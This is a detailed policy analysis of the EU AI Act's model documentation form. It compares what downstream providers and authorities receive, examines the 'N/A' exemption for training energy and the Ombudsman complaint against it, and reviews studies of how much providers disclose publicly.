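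COMMUNIA has the better legal argument, because the Code is voluntary and a company may promise more than the law requires. As COMMUNIA also pointed out, in practice the Code can go only as far as providers are willing to sign. But eco's concern has some practical force, because the gap analysis expected of non-signatories can lead officials to judge everyone by a promise that only signatories made.

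As a compromise, the joint industry paper suggested that the Code separate what the Act requires from additional measures that are merely encouraged. The final form doesn't do this. It also lacks the December table's column of legal references, so a provider can't see from the form which entries come from the annex and which are extra. The form's main explanation of an entry's legal basis is a footnote that cites the annex's requirement to document energy consumption as the basis for the inference computation entry.

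The final recitals limit how far the documentation can grow without a new version of the Code. Under these recitals, signatories may need to take account of market and technological developments when they provide information, but "without exceeding the Commitments" in the chapter. If a new training method becomes common, a signatory might have to describe it under the existing field on the training process, but the recitals would not justify adding a field for emissions.

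A provider that hasn't signed the Code must still comply with Article 53, but it doesn't have to provide the extra items merely because they are on the form. The Commission's endorsement makes the Code one acceptable way to comply, but it doesn't make every entry on the form a legal requirement.

On the annex's wording, a non-signatory could therefore leave out proof of authenticity and the list of additional assets. It would still have to describe any screening for illegal data, and it should record the EU release date and explain its rights to third-party data, because the annex's items already cover these. Leaving out the name of a base model would be risky because it would make the account of the model's development incomplete.

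Non-signatories also can't rely on the form where it requires less than the annex. They need to have the exact number of parameters and the technical means of integration ready for both the AI Office and national authorities. Signatories are safer in practice because the Commission has accepted the Code.

If a non-signatory leaves one of the form's extra items out of its documentation, the AI Office could still ask for it, for example by asking which model the provider had fine-tuned. The provider might then have to find the answer before the request's deadline, whereas a signatory should have recorded it before releasing its model.

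## What downstream providers receive, compared with Annex XII

Annex XII of the AI Act lists the minimum information that a model provider must give companies building AI systems on its model. Unlike Annex XI, it does not vary with the model's size or risk profile, so providers of small models also owe every applicable item. The table compares the list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* with the answers that the form marks for downstream providers.

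| Point | What the annex requires | What downstream providers receive | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General description of the model, including items (a) to (h) | Provider's legal name; model name and versions; names of any base models | More |
| 1(a) | Intended tasks; type and nature of AI systems that can contain the model | Intended or restricted uses; suitable or unsuitable systems | Match, unless the provider lists only exclusions |
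| 1(b) | Acceptable use policies | Link, copy or statement that none exists | Match |
| 1(c) | Date of release; methods of distribution | First release date and EU release date; channels open to downstream providers | More |
| 1(d) | How the model interacts, or can interact, with outside hardware or software, where applicable | Required hardware and software | Slightly less |
| 1(e) | Versions of relevant software, where applicable | Required software, with versions | Match |
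| 1(f) | Architecture; number of parameters | General description of the architecture; size band | Less |
| 1(g) | Modality and format of inputs and outputs | Types of input and output | Match, except for format |
| 1(h) | Licence | Type of licence; list of other released assets | Less on the licence, more on assets |
| 2 | Description of the model's elements and development process, including items (a) to (c) | Data curation, but nothing on the training process | Less |
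| 2(a) | Technical means of integration, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools | General description | Match |
| 2(b) | Modality, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Types and maximum sizes | Match, except for format |
| 2(c) | Information on training, testing and validation data, where applicable, including type, provenance and curation | Tick-boxes for type and provenance; general description of curation | Match |

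The size band hides the exact parameter count only from customers who use the model over the internet, since anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters. Those customers need the exact number least, because someone else runs the hardware. The band is also easier to justify for downstream providers than for national authorities, since Article 53(1)(b) expressly protects trade secrets and Article 53(1)(a) does not.

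The gap in point 2 is more serious. The annex requires a description of the model's development process, and the word "including" suggests that this description should cover more than the three items listed below it. The form reserves both of its fields on the training process for the authorities. The December 2024 draft did the same, and cited only Annex XI as the basis for that information.

Point 1(d) of Annex XII covers anything a model can interact with, while the form covers only what a customer needs to run it. If a model can search a company's database but works without one, point 1(d) covers that ability and the form does not. A provider could mention it under the technical means of integration.

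The name of a base model is probably the most useful addition for a customer, who can then look up what the original developer has published about it.

### A firm building a recruitment tool

Suppose a software firm in Lisbon wants to use another company's model, accessed over the internet, to build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The Act treats such tools as high-risk, so from 2 December 2027 the firm will have duties on risk management, data quality and accuracy, among others.

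A firm building a tool to compare job applicants can use its copy of the form to check the model's input limit and acceptable use policy. If the maximum input is 128,000 tokens and a typical CV takes 1,000, the model can compare about 100 applicants at once, with room for instructions. If the policy rules out hiring decisions, the firm needs a different model.

The field on suitable AI systems is less helpful. One of its examples is "decision support systems", which would cover a CV-ranking tool, but a model provider could give that answer without having considered recruitment. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have given downstream providers a list of the types of high-risk system, if any, that could contain the model. Industry critics thought such a list could confuse downstream providers. The Lisbon firm would have learned from it whether the model provider accepted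 recruitment as a use, but not whether the model was good at it.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes categories of information that suppliers may need to share with makers of high-risk systems. Schnurr, a professor of information systems, wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE. Members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series it belongs to. The table compares his proposals with the firm's copy of the form.

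| The firm's duty | What it may need from the model provider | What its copy contains |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Intended purpose; known risks and measures against them; scope of testing | Intended or restricted uses |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Content, quality and gaps in the data; bias correction; results of bias assessments | Type, provenance and curation |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Average performance and how it varies; causes of deterioration; test procedures; vulnerabilities and updates | Nothing |
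| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Which logs the model provider keeps; access to relevant ones | Nothing |
| Monitoring and serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | New risks; incidents in other systems that use the model; corrections | Nothing |

The firm can fill some of these gaps by testing its own tool. It could submit 1,000 CVs twice, once under men's names and once under women's. If the tool shortlists 300 of the first set and 240 of the second, the firm knows it has a problem, but not whether the cause is the model's training data, the provider's later fine-tuning or the firm's own instructions to the model. It can change its instructions and test again, but it depends on the provider for the other two causes. The form's field on bias measures would be a starting point, but only the authorities receive it.

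Testing for ethnic bias with real applicants' data is harder. The Digital Omnibus allows the use of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only where strictly necessary, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The firm could use invented CVs instead, but these may not resemble the ones it will receive.

The firm also cannot yet use technical standards to work out what to ask for. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, the one on quality management.

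### Capabilities and limitations

The form's downstream column nearly covers Annex XII, but it does much less to give downstream providers the good understanding of a model's capabilities and limitations that Article 53(1)(b) also requires.

In the Lisbon firm's copy, the types of input and the intended uses loosely describe the model's capabilities, and the size limits and prohibited uses describe its limitations. But a model can accept Portuguese text, have "data analysis" among its intended uses and still misread Portuguese job titles. The form has no field for evaluation results, so it has nowhere to record how often this happens.

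The law goes beyond a fixed list because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 101*, downstream providers need a good understanding of models both to build them into products and to meet their own legal obligations. The recital also calls for "proportionate" transparency measures, so it does not support giving these providers everything the authorities receive.

### Further information on request

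Measure 1.2 of the Code is meant to close this gap by letting downstream providers ask for any further information they need, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A signatory must answer within a reasonable time and no later than 14 days after the request, so a simple question should get an answer sooner. The Code allows more time in exceptional circumstances but does not define them.

A small firm would have found the phrase "in a timely manner" in Oliver and Bommasani's March 2025 draft hard to enforce, but that draft did not make the additional information depend on a request. The final version sets a deadline, but downstream providers have to request the information, so they need to know what to ask for. If the model provider has found that its model ranks CVs with career breaks too low, and the Lisbon firm does not ask about career breaks, the measure does not oblige the provider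 to mention the problem, although Article 53(1)(b) arguably does.

Oliver and Bommasani also narrowed the final measure to capabilities and limitations "relevant for" the model's integration into the downstream provider's own system. The Lisbon firm could ask how the model handles CVs, but probably not how well it writes software. The firm would do best to ask for specific information, such as the results of any tests comparing the model's treatment of men and women with the same qualifications. A request for everything the provider knows about bias would be easier to refuse as unnecessary.

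The model provider could also argue that bias results are not yet necessary for compliance, because the firm has no high-risk duties until December 2027. It might add that some tools will never face those duties in full. Cooley explains that a system lawfully on the market before the deadline can stay there without additional obligations as long as its design does not change significantly. The firm can reasonably reply that it needs to understand the model's limitations while it is designing the tool.

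The measure covers information and does not clearly oblige a signatory to run new tests. If the provider has never measured bias in hiring, it can comply by saying so within 14 days. That answer would still be useful to the firm, which would know that it had to do all the testing itself.

The Code's 14-day limit applies only to signatories. Other providers have the same duty under Article 53(1)(b), which sets no deadline for answering questions.

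### Written agreements for high-risk systems

Once the high-risk rules apply, the Lisbon firm will have a second way to get information. Article 25(4) of the Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. This could cover test results, access to logs and warnings about newly discovered faults. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such agreements.

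The article exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. A developer that does not have to complete the form because its model is open-source could therefore still have to help the maker of a recruitment tool.

It is unclear how far the duty reaches. The Lisbon firm might buy the model through a cloud company, or as part of another firm's chatbot, and have no contract with the developer. Schnurr recommends that each company deal with its direct supplier, which would then obtain what it needs from its own suppliers. He would limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Under his approach, someone who only downloaded an open model would usually have no claim on its developer.

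Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it. This would protect a developer that never meant its model to screen job applicants. It would also give developers an easy way to avoid the extra work, which could leave the Lisbon firm with few good models for recruitment. The Commission could settle some of these points in its guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, which are on a Commission list reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

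He calls the form a "natural starting point" for working out what information makers of high-risk systems may seek from model suppliers. He expects some high-risk duties to require more than the form covers, because it is written for models in every kind of use.

### If the model provider refuses

The Lisbon firm can choose another model or negotiate, though a small customer has little leverage over a large developer. It can also complain to the European Commission, which opened a channel for downstream providers on 31 July 2026.

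To lodge a complaint, the firm completes and signs a form, in any official EU language, and emails it. The firm must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, and the European Commission encourages it to attach evidence. Under Article 89, the complaint must identify the model provider's point of contact, set out the facts and give reasons for believing that the provider broke specific provisions. A firm that has kept its dated request and the reply will have most of what the complaint requires.

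A downstream provider's complaint has to concern Articles 53 to 55 of the Act. Missing the Code's 14-day limit does not in itself infringe those articles, so the downstream provider should argue that without the information it lacks the understanding that Article 53(1)(b) guarantees, which the delay would help to show. If the model was on the market before 2 August 2025, a complaint made before the transition period ends in August 2027 would probably fail.

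A firm that is still choosing a model may be unable to complain. Article 53(1)(b) protects companies that "intend to integrate" a model, but the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* describes the complaint channel as open to providers whose systems already contain one. The general complaints tool does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55 either. If the Lisbon firm asks about bias before choosing a model, it may have a right to the answer but no formal way to complain about a refusal. It could still write to the AI Office, which can investigate on its own initiative.

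The European Commission handles complaints confidentially but does not accept anonymous ones through this channel. A model provider that learned of a complaint about a specific unanswered question could probably guess who made it. People with a professional connection to a provider can report some violations anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

In its instructions, the Commission promises to examine complaints, but it does not promise the complainant the missing information. It also sets no deadline for a decision, and a firm about to launch a product may not be able to wait.

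### Arguments over the length of the column

The best argument for keeping the downstream providers' column short is that it protects trade secrets. The authorities are few and have a clear legal duty of confidentiality, while a popular model may have thousands of downstream providers. Some could be competitors, since under the Code a company qualifies as a downstream provider merely by intending to build on the model. Schnurr notes that suppliers may regard even performance figures as commercially sensitive, and that attackers could exploit details of a model's vulnerabilities.

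The Center for Data Innovation (2024) argued that different audiences need different levels of disclosure and that too much information could overwhelm them. It considered model cards, which are short documents describing a model, particularly useful for downstream providers. Many developers publish these cards, so downstream providers may still be informed even if the form's column for them is short.

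The appliedAI Institute for Europe was among those that objected, in *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers*, its response to the March 2025 draft. The institute is a German non-profit that trains start-ups, smaller companies and public bodies, many of which build on other companies' models. It feared that missing information on architecture, data management and energy use might prevent makers of high-risk systems from complying with the Act. The final form gives them a general description of the architecture and data curation, but no information on energy use or measures against bias.

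The appliedAI Institute for Europe accepted that developers might publish the missing facts elsewhere, but wanted them in a document under the Code so that customers could be surer of their accuracy. This is a fair answer to the argument from model cards, because a developer decides what goes into its card, whereas signatories must check the form's contents for quality and keep old versions. The institute also asked the drafters to publish any reasons for withholding information, such as trade secrets or security, but the final chapter gives none for individual fields.

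Schnurr warns that suppliers with many customers could face a flood of broad or speculative requests, which would delay answers to legitimate ones. A short column makes such requests more likely, which weakens the argument for keeping it short to reduce the burden on developers. If 200 makers of recruitment tools each ask the same developer about bias, the developer has to answer 200 times, with 14 days for each reply. One more answer in the standard document could satisfy many of those requests.

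Dividing the fields by sensitivity would be better. A competitor could learn something from the exact training compute, but the Lisbon firm would learn almost nothing from it. The field on bias measures has a recommended length of 200 words, which is enough to describe what the developer tried without revealing much about how it built the model. Developers could provide detailed test results on request, under a confidentiality agreement.

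## Energy and inference: the "N/A" answer and the complaint against it

The last part of the form has four entries on energy, and only the AI Office and national authorities receive the answers. For training, the provider gives the energy used, in megawatt-hours, and explains how it measured or estimated the figure. For inference (running the finished model to answer requests), it gives an amount of computation, in floating-point operations, and describes the task and hardware on which the figure is based.

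A provider that lacks critical information from a supplier may answer "N/A" for training energy. Annex XI has no such exception. A member of the European Parliament complained about this difference to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions.

### Estimating the energy used for training

A company that trains models in its own data centre can read the meters. One that rents chips from a cloud company will often have to estimate, and the form allows it to work from the computing resources it used. The simplest method is:

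E = N × 24 × P

Here E is the energy in kilowatt-hours, N is the number of hardware days, and P is the average power per chip in kilowatts, including each chip's share of the power used by cooling and other equipment.

The form's sample answer on training time includes 2 × 10^5 days on Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Assuming 1 kilowatt per chip, which leaves 300 watts for everything else, the training would use 4,800 megawatt-hours. The table shows how changing one assumption affects that figure.

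| Change | Megawatt-hours |
|---|---|
| None | 4,800 |
| 0.8 kilowatts per chip, because chips were often waiting for data | 3,800 |
| 1.3 kilowatts per chip, because cooling was inefficient | 6,200 |
| 1.5 × 10^5 hardware days, the least that rounds to 2 × 10^5 | 3,600 |
| 2.5 × 10^5 hardware days, the most that rounds to 2 × 10^5 | 6,000 |
| Experiments and failed runs add 30% | 6,200 |
| The sample's 4 × 10^5 days on the older A100 chip, at 0.6 kilowatts, also count | 10,600 |

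The form requires only one significant figure for hardware days, so rounding alone can shift the result by a quarter. An official can therefore use hardware days to catch an energy figure that is ten times too low, but not one that is 20% too low.

The 30% for experiments raises a problem of definition, because the form does not specify whether "energy used for training" includes abandoned runs, small-scale trials or the generation of synthetic data. Two providers that used the same amount of electricity could honestly report different figures. The recommended 100 words for explaining their method are enough to state what they counted, though they may not think to do so.

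The form's sample answer for energy, 1.0 × 10^2 megawatt-hours, only illustrates the format. At 1 kilowatt per chip, that much energy would cover about 4,200 hardware days, a small fraction of the number in the sample answer on training time.

### Why the inference entry is in operations

In a footnote to the form, Oliver and Bommasani treat a model's energy consumption as the sum of the energy used in training and in inference. They limit the inference entry to computation because the energy used in inference depends on more than the model.

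A customer that downloads a model can run it on new chips in an efficient data centre or on old ones in a badly cooled server room. A given task takes roughly the same number of operations in both places but different amounts of electricity. The form's sample answer is 5.1 × 10^17 operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second and draws 1 kilowatt would use about 0.35 kilowatt-hours on that work. Chips often run far below that speed when they generate text, because they spend much of their time fetching the model's parameters from memory. At a tenth of the speed and the same power, the work would take 3.5 kilowatt-hours.

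This is a good reason not to make a provider guess how much energy its customers use. It is a weaker reason when the provider runs the model itself, as the developers of the best-known chatbots do, because it can then measure its own consumption. The footnote treats inference energy as part of what the annex covers, yet the form lets this provider leave it out. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026), a legal news service's summary of a Commission announcement, also describes the legal duty as covering both training and operations. The annex lets providers who don't know their energy consumption base the figure on computing resources, but they still have to produce one.

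The hardware description nearly makes up for this, but the form does not require the benchmark's duration. The description's example is 64 A100 chips. An official who also knew that the benchmark took ten minutes could estimate the energy at about 6.4 kilowatt-hours, assuming 0.6 kilowatts per chip.

Comparisons between models are also difficult because each provider chooses its own task. The task suggested in the form is generating 100,000 tokens, but a provider could use another number or another kind of task. Comparisons can mislead even when the task is the same. If one model needs half as many operations per token as another but generates ten times as many tokens to answer a question, as models that reason at length can do, it would look twice as efficient on the form but use five times as much computation per answer.

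The form also does not record how much people use a model, which can affect its total energy use more than training does. For example, a model might need 4,800 megawatt-hours to train and perform 1.5 × 10^16 operations to generate 100,000 tokens. Generating those tokens on the slower of the two chips above would take about 0.1 kilowatt-hours. If customers generated 100 billion tokens a day, the model would use about 100 megawatt-hours daily, and inference would overtake training in total energy use in about seven weeks.

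### When a provider may answer "N/A"

The form allows "N/A" for training energy only if the model provider cannot estimate the amount "due to the lack of critical information from a compute or hardware provider". The model provider should then state in the methodology entry what type of information it lacks. It might write that its cloud company did not disclose which chips the training ran on. The inference entries have no equivalent option.

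Read strictly, the clause covers very few cases. A provider can't answer "N/A" just because it doesn't know the exact consumption, since the form points providers to an estimate from computing resources. Another field requires providers to report their hardware days to the AI Office, by type of chip. A provider that completes that field has most of what it needs for the calculation above, so an "N/A" for energy would need a good explanation, such as that the chip's maker does not publish its power draw.

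Even a provider that doesn't know its hardware days can roughly estimate its energy use from its training compute. A chip that runs at 4 × 10^14 operations per second and draws 1 kilowatt performs about 1.4 × 10^21 operations per megawatt-hour. Training that took 7.0 × 10^24 operations would use about 4,900 megawatt-hours, or 9,700 if the chips were half as efficient. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, but it would still distinguish a model that used 5,000 megawatt-hours from one that used 100.

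The clause can also be read much more loosely. The form does not define "critical", and it does not require the provider to ask its supplier for the information or keep evidence of a refusal, so a provider that never asked also "lacks" the information. The form also does not exclude suppliers in the provider's own corporate group, so a developer could in theory attribute the missing information to a sister company that runs its data centres.

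Point 2(e) of Annex XI requires the "known or estimated" energy consumption of the model. A provider that does not know the consumption may base the figure on the computing resources used. Giving a training figure on the form meets this requirement for training. A provider that answers "N/A" gives neither a known nor an estimated figure, and the annex provides no other option. Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guidance page from Germany's network regulator, describes the duty in the same way, refers providers to the form and mentions no exemption for missing information.

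The best defence of the clause is that developers cannot document what they have no means of finding out, and a small developer has little power to make a large cloud company reveal how its servers work. But the developer chooses its cloud company and can ask for energy data before signing the contract. The annex's opening words, which adjust the documentation to a model's size and risk profile, also do little to justify the clause, since the clause treats start-ups and the largest developers alike.

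When a provider answers "N/A", national authorities lose more than the AI Office, which can still estimate the energy use itself from the hardware days. National authorities receive only the order of magnitude of the training compute. With the chip assumed above, 10^24 operations would correspond to about 700 megawatt-hours and 10^25 to about 7,000.

As with the form's other shortfalls, a non-signatory can't rely on the clause and should have an estimate ready. A signatory that answers "N/A" for a good reason is probably safe in practice, but the AI Office could still ask it for an estimate.

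### Lagodinsky's complaint

Energy use was already a difficult subject when the EU negotiated the Act. According to Euronews, Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of sector for AI policy, said at an event in November 2024 that the negotiators had found no legally workable way to measure AI's effect on energy consumption. She said "it was hardly possible to measure it" and that the Commission was looking for benchmarks.

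Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act throughout the legislative process, objected to the form soon after the final Code appeared. In the MLex article *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that Lagodinsky wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen on 29 July 2025, calling the exemption a last-minute loophole that defied the legal text. He urged the Commission to fix it when it assessed whether the Code was adequate. The Commission and the AI Board endorsed the Code three days after his letter.

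The Commission told him that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it to match the Act.

Lagodinsky then complained to the Ombudsman. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 30 October 2025) summarises the complaint's two main arguments: that the exemption violates the binding text of the Act, and that it makes the transparency obligations unenforceable. The first is strong, for the reasons above. The second is overstated, because the AI Office can demand further information and fine a provider for a misleading answer. Still, it would be hard for the Office to prove that a provider had the information it said it lacked.

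The Green Software Foundation, a non-profit that promotes lower-emission software, also calls the exemption a loophole and thinks it could undermine the disclosure rules. Its summary lists energy consumption during inference among the form's contents, though for inference the form covers only computation.

The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry (case 3162/2025/MIK) on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). The European Ombudsman's *What's new* (2026) gives the case title as "How the European Commission assessed energy consumption provisions of the Code of Practice". The title focuses on the Commission's conduct because the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, not the experts who wrote the Code or the companies that signed it.

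The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the notice that announced the inquiry, sets out what Anjinho wanted from the Commission:

- a response to the complainant's specific concerns about energy reporting
- an explanation of why the Commission believed it had no power to assess individual elements of the Code
- the reasoning it would use to decide whether to approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would give the Code "general validity" across the EU

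She asked for a first meeting by 20 March 2026.

The Commission has a point about amendments, because companies decided whether to sign a particular text and could hardly be bound by changes the Commission made alone. Its position on assessment is harder to defend, because judging whether the Code covers Article 53 seems to require comparing individual provisions with the Act. The Commission could have endorsed the Code and added that providers must still give an estimate of their energy use.

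Lagodinsky himself suggested the implementing act, so that the Code would apply uniformly across the EU. But if the Commission approved the Code with the "N/A" clause intact, providers would have a stronger argument that the exemption was lawful. An implementing act cannot override the Act itself, but a company could cite the approval as evidence of how the Commission reads the annex. The suggestion would help his case only if the drafters corrected the clause first.

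Anjinho announced the end of the inquiry on 8 October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives for energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). Her encouragement does not bind the Commission, so the end of the inquiry did not in itself change the form. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, explains in its notes on a different complaint that the Ombudsman can issue recommendations but cannot enforce decisions.

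The Commission could act on her encouragement without revising the Code. The AI Office could announce that it expects an estimate from any provider that knows its hardware days or training compute, and send a request for information to those that still answer "N/A". Removing the clause, however, would require a revision.

### The missing rules on measurement

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on measurement under Article 53(5), so providers still choose and describe their own methods.

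The preparatory work was still at an early stage in spring 2026. In April the Commission opened a consultation of AI developers and others for a study on energy-efficient and low-emission AI. Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* reports that the answers would contribute to a measurement framework for the Act's energy objectives. The consultation ended on 15 May, and Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* still described the framework as a possibility. The study covers training and inference, and the Commission may also use it to design an energy and emissions label for AI.

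A delegated act could remove most of the uncertainty in the worked estimate. It could define which experiments and failed runs count as training, and set a default power figure for each type of chip and a default allowance for cooling. A provider whose cloud company refused to disclose energy consumption could then use the defaults, and would have little excuse for answering "N/A". For inference, the act could set a standard task and require providers to measure how much electricity it uses on specified hardware.

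A delegated act would not automatically remove the exemption. The words "in the absence of a delegated act" apply to the description of the provider's method, while the permission to enter "N/A" is in the entry above and has no such condition. A signatory could argue that the permission still applied, but the AI Office could reply that a provider with official default values no longer lacks critical information.

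Technical standards could also cover energy documentation. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the Commission issues requests for standards on the energy and resource efficiency of AI models and systems under Article 40(2) of the Act. A harmonised standard on energy documentation would give providers a presumption of compliance, which the Code does not.

The Commission has also proposed a common rating scheme for data centres and is consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December 2026, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The scheme would rate the facilities where companies train and run models, not the models themselves. If the ratings came with published figures on cooling and other overheads, a developer that rents chips could use those figures in its estimate, but it would still need to know which data centre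 its supplier had used.

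## How much of the form providers answer in public

The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing their Model Documentation but does not require it. Outsiders therefore have to rely on documents that providers publish for other reasons, such as model cards, technical papers and help pages. Several research teams have checked these documents against the form or a similar list. Their findings cover only what providers disclose publicly, which may be much less than what they have recorded privately or given to the AI Office.

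IAPP reported that when the final Code appeared, a group of members of the European Parliament, including Lagodinsky, alleged that the Commission had allowed elements on public transparency to be removed at the last minute. That complaint does not fit the form well, because earlier drafts also reserved the documentation for authorities and downstream providers. Aleph Alpha's *A Signature and a Stance*, which explains why the company signed the Code, praises transparency "especially toward downstream providers, modifiers and public authorities", a list that does not include the general public.

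### The MÖVE matrix

The most direct comparison with the form comes from a benchmark for the German public sector. In *MÖVE* (2026), Dalerci, Michael and colleagues at Bundesdruckerei, Germany's state-owned security printer, assessed 39 models from 13 providers to help public bodies choose one. Most of the benchmark tests how well models perform tasks such as summarising German documents, but one part, the Transparency Matrix, scores what providers have published.

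The matrix has 21 questions, 20 of them taken from the final form. The last is whether the provider has signed the Code. For each question, a model receives 0 points for no public information, 1 for partial information and 2 for clear and verifiable information. Two team members scored the models independently, using only providers' websites, official model cards and the developers' own papers. An AI agent then scored the same answers, and a team member reviewed the 27.4% of cases where its scores differed from the human ones.

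The 20 questions cover 19 of the form's 36 fields. Dalerci and colleagues included only information that the AI Office can request, so they excluded the fields on integration, hardware and software. They also left out much that the AI Office receives, including the types of input and output, the number of data points, the training time in days and the computation used for inference. Two of their labels are misleading. The question labelled "data curation" reproduces the form's field on how the provider obtained and selected its data, and the one labelled "training time" reproduces the entry on training compute.

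The models scored 26.9 out of 42 on average, or 64%. The table shows the average percentage score for five of the subject areas.

| Area | All models | Signatories' models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and properties | 97.0% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Distribution and access | 81.2% | 76.8% | 84.9% |
| Use | 54.3% | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Training and data | 48.4% | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computing resources and energy | 11.5% | 5.6% | 16.7% |

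Basic identification, such as the model's name and release date, scored 93.6%, partly because Dalerci and colleagues marked generously. They gave full marks for authenticity where the context made a model's origin clear, since a strict reading of the form would have penalised any provider that had not published a file hash. They did the same for methods of access.

The next table lists the questions for which the paper reports how many models had no public information, along with the recipients the form specifies.

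| Field | Models with nothing public | Recipients on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Types of AI system | 38 of 39 | All three |
| Energy used for training | 33 | AI Office and national authorities |
| Method of measuring energy | 31 | AI Office and national authorities |
| Measures to detect unsuitable data | 20 | AI Office and national authorities |
| Measures against bias | 15 | AI Office and national authorities |

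The field on AI systems differs from the others because secrecy cannot explain why it is blank. Signatories must give this answer to every downstream provider, so they have little reason to hide it. Dalerci and colleagues think providers rarely list suitable systems because they market their models as useful for almost anything. Some providers may have written such a list only for the form, and others may never have written one.

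A blank for energy or data could mean that the provider has no answer or that it reserves the answer for the authorities, and the matrix cannot distinguish between the two. The matrix also includes many models that providers did not yet have to document. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, for example, were on the market before August 2025, so the transition period covers them. Other models in the sample probably fall under the open-source exemption. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a provider has broken the law.

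The matrix and the law also differ on fine-tuned models. The lowest score, 18, went to Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral 8x7B, which Nous Research made by fine-tuning a Mistral model. Dalerci and colleagues observe that such developers usually document their own changes without repeating what the original developer disclosed about data and computing. The Code requires modifiers to document only their own changes.

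### Whether signatories publish more

Eighteen of the 39 models came from four signatories: Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. These models averaged 27.6 points and the rest averaged 26.3, but signing the Code is worth two points in the matrix. On the 20 questions about documentation, the signatories' models averaged about 25.6, slightly less than the other models.

Providers scored lowest on computing resources and energy, at 5.6%, or about 6 of the 108 points available across all 18 models. They scored higher on use, probably because companies that sell access to a model need an acceptable use policy to control what customers do with it.

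The comparison suggests that signatories were not widely publishing their answers to the form by mid-2026. If they had been, they should have disclosed much more than the other group. It doesn't show that signing makes a company more secretive because, as Dalerci and colleagues point out, the other group contains more open models, and publishing a model's weights also makes its architecture and means of access public.

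### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford University started the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023 to score major AI companies on what they disclose. Its 100 indicators cover subjects including data, computing resources, distribution and downstream use, so it overlaps with several parts of the form. Bommasani, who co-drafted the form, has also worked on the index.

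*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37. According to Dalerci and colleagues' summary of its findings, the two least transparent areas were training data and computing. Both are also weak areas in the MÖVE matrix, which used a different sample and scoring method, so the pattern is probably real.

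The average combines subjects that overlap with the form and others that don't, so it doesn't measure the share of the form that companies answer in public. It also dates from December 2025, eight months before enforcement began.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 ranking. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that these companies share an incentive to avoid a low score but have little incentive to stand out. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and worked with the index's researchers to update their disclosures scored considerably higher. AI21 Labs, for instance, rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

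A company that has signed the Code should already have gathered the form's contents in one place, so publishing the answers it doesn't regard as sensitive would take little extra work. The effort of compiling an energy figure is then no longer a good excuse for publishing nothing on energy.

### Mentions of the Act on Hugging Face

Smaller developers often publish on Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million models. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched for references to the Act in about 4.2 million cards there, which describe models, datasets and demonstration applications. The models, datasets and applications were created by 2 September 2026, a month after enforcement began. The researchers also searched users' discussions and developers' notes on changes to their files.

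The search terms were the Act's names, its number and the abbreviation "AIA". Two people read all 2,000 matching cards and sorted them into categories. They discarded cards in other languages, as well as false matches. Many of the false matches came from "aia", the code for the Arosi language. This left 1,394 cards that mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,012 were for models, which is about one in every 2,000 model cards.

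Of those 1,012 cards, 955 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually a paragraph or less. Some developers declared that their model complied, while others made users responsible for complying. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found references to Article 53 among these statements but did not count them. They also did not count how many cards follow Annex XI or Annex XII, so their study can't show how many developers have published the equivalent of a completed form.

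A few developers argued that the Act did not apply to them. One relied on a threshold of 10^23 operations as if it were in the Act, but it comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. In a discussion about another model, the owner of the image generator Stable Diffusion said it had retired versions 2.0 and 2.1 partly to prepare for the Act; withdrawing an old model is one way to avoid having to document it.

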